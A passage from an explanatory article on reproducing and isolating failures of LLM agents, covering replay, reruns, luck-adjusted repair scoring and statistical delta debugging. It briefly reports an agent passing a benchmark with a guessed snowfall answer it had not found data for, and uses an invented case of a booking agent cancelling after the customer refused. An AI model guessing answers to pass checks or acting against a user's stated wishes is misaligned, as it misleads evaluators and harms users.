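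| Cases in which all three attempts had the same failure | 41.4% | 52.4% |

The failing step ran live, so even a perfect replay of the earlier steps couldn't guarantee the same failure. In one case, Wikipedia answered normally in the original run but returned an error during the replay. The recorded part had just two or three steps in 71% of cases. Replay's advantage over a complete rerun was about 10 percentage points in those cases and about 26 when replay covered at least nine steps. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its verdicts found five errors and three unclear cases.

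### Repaired, or only lucky?

If a developer changes a prompt and the next run succeeds, the change may not be the reason. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A failed task can also succeed by chance when it is rerun. In one failed run, the task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the pages that the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. In a rerun with no changes, the agent still didn't find the data but gave the expected answer of 30%, admitting that it relied on general weather patterns. The benchmark accepted the answer.

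They then compared several ways of repairing the 536 failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Rerun after the agents reflected on their answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Restart at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Restart at a suspicious step, with advice on the symptom | 1 | 20.2% |

Asking the agents to reflect did no better than trying again. The targeted restart did much better than a random one, so luck explains little of its success. But the random restart lacked both the right choice of step and the advice, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

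*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures how much correcting one action raises an agent's success rate. It restores the state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action with a corrected one, and lets the agent continue five times. To account for luck, it also restores the same state and repeats the original action, again with five continuations, and subtracts that success rate from the first. If the corrected action led to success in four of five runs and the original in one of five, the correction would score 60 percentage points, rather than the 80 it would score without the subtraction.

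Five runs give only a rough estimate for a single failure, since each run shifts the success rate by 20 points. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that occurred in at least two of three attempts at the task, so their results provide little evidence about rare failures like the booking agent's.

### Shortening a failing conversation

A long failing conversation often contains messages unrelated to the failure. Delta debugging removes parts of an input and keeps each removal if the failure still occurs. It stops when the input is 1-minimal, meaning the failure would no longer occur if any single remaining part were removed. A shorter failing input may still exist, because removing two parts together might preserve the failure.

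The standard method runs each candidate once, which doesn't work when the results vary. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) run each candidate 30 times by default. They use Fisher's exact test to compare its failure rate with the original's, and a second statistical test to check that the failure is still the same.

Suppose the booking customer sends five messages: she identifies herself, asks about baggage, asks to cancel, asks about the refund and finally says no. In this invented example, the agent cancels anyway in 12 of 30 live runs. This rate is far higher than the earlier one in 44 because the earlier runs used many different conversations.

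| Conversation | Wrong cancellations | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All five messages | 12 of 30 (40%) | |
| Without the baggage question | 13 of 30 (43%) | Leave it out |
| Without the baggage and refund questions | 2 of 30 (7%) | Put the refund question back |

The first removal made no detectable difference. After the second, the failure rate fell from 40% to 7%. If the true rates were equal, a change at least that large in either direction would occur about 0.5% of the time. The developer now knows to look at how the agent handles a question that comes between its request for confirmation and the customer's answer.

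Running each candidate only once could easily have misled the developer. The conversation without the baggage question still fails about 40% of the time, so a single run would have had about a 60% chance of passing. If it had passed, the developer would have kept the irrelevant message.

Thirty runs can also miss a real change. If a removal had cut the number of failures from 12 to 6, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.16, which is usually too high to count as evidence of a difference. The developer should therefore compare each candidate with the original conversation, as Valle and colleagues do, because several small losses could add up unnoticed if each candidate were compared only with the previous one.

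At a minute per conversation, 30 runs of a candidate take half an hour if done one after another. Recorded outputs save little time, because removing a message changes the history behind every later model call, so those calls have to run live. Valle and colleagues also tried a version that runs each candidate once, keeps shortening the input if the failure appears, and does the 30 runs later. If those runs don't confirm the failure, it goes back to a longer input. Its median time was shorter in all six tests of an elevator control system, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

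In those elevator tests, the shortened inputs reproduced the failure more often than the originals, probably because the removed parts had added irrelevant variation. The study covered elevators and a small robot, so language-model agents may behave differently. An agent that fails because of a long, confusing history might fail less often as the conversation gets shorter.
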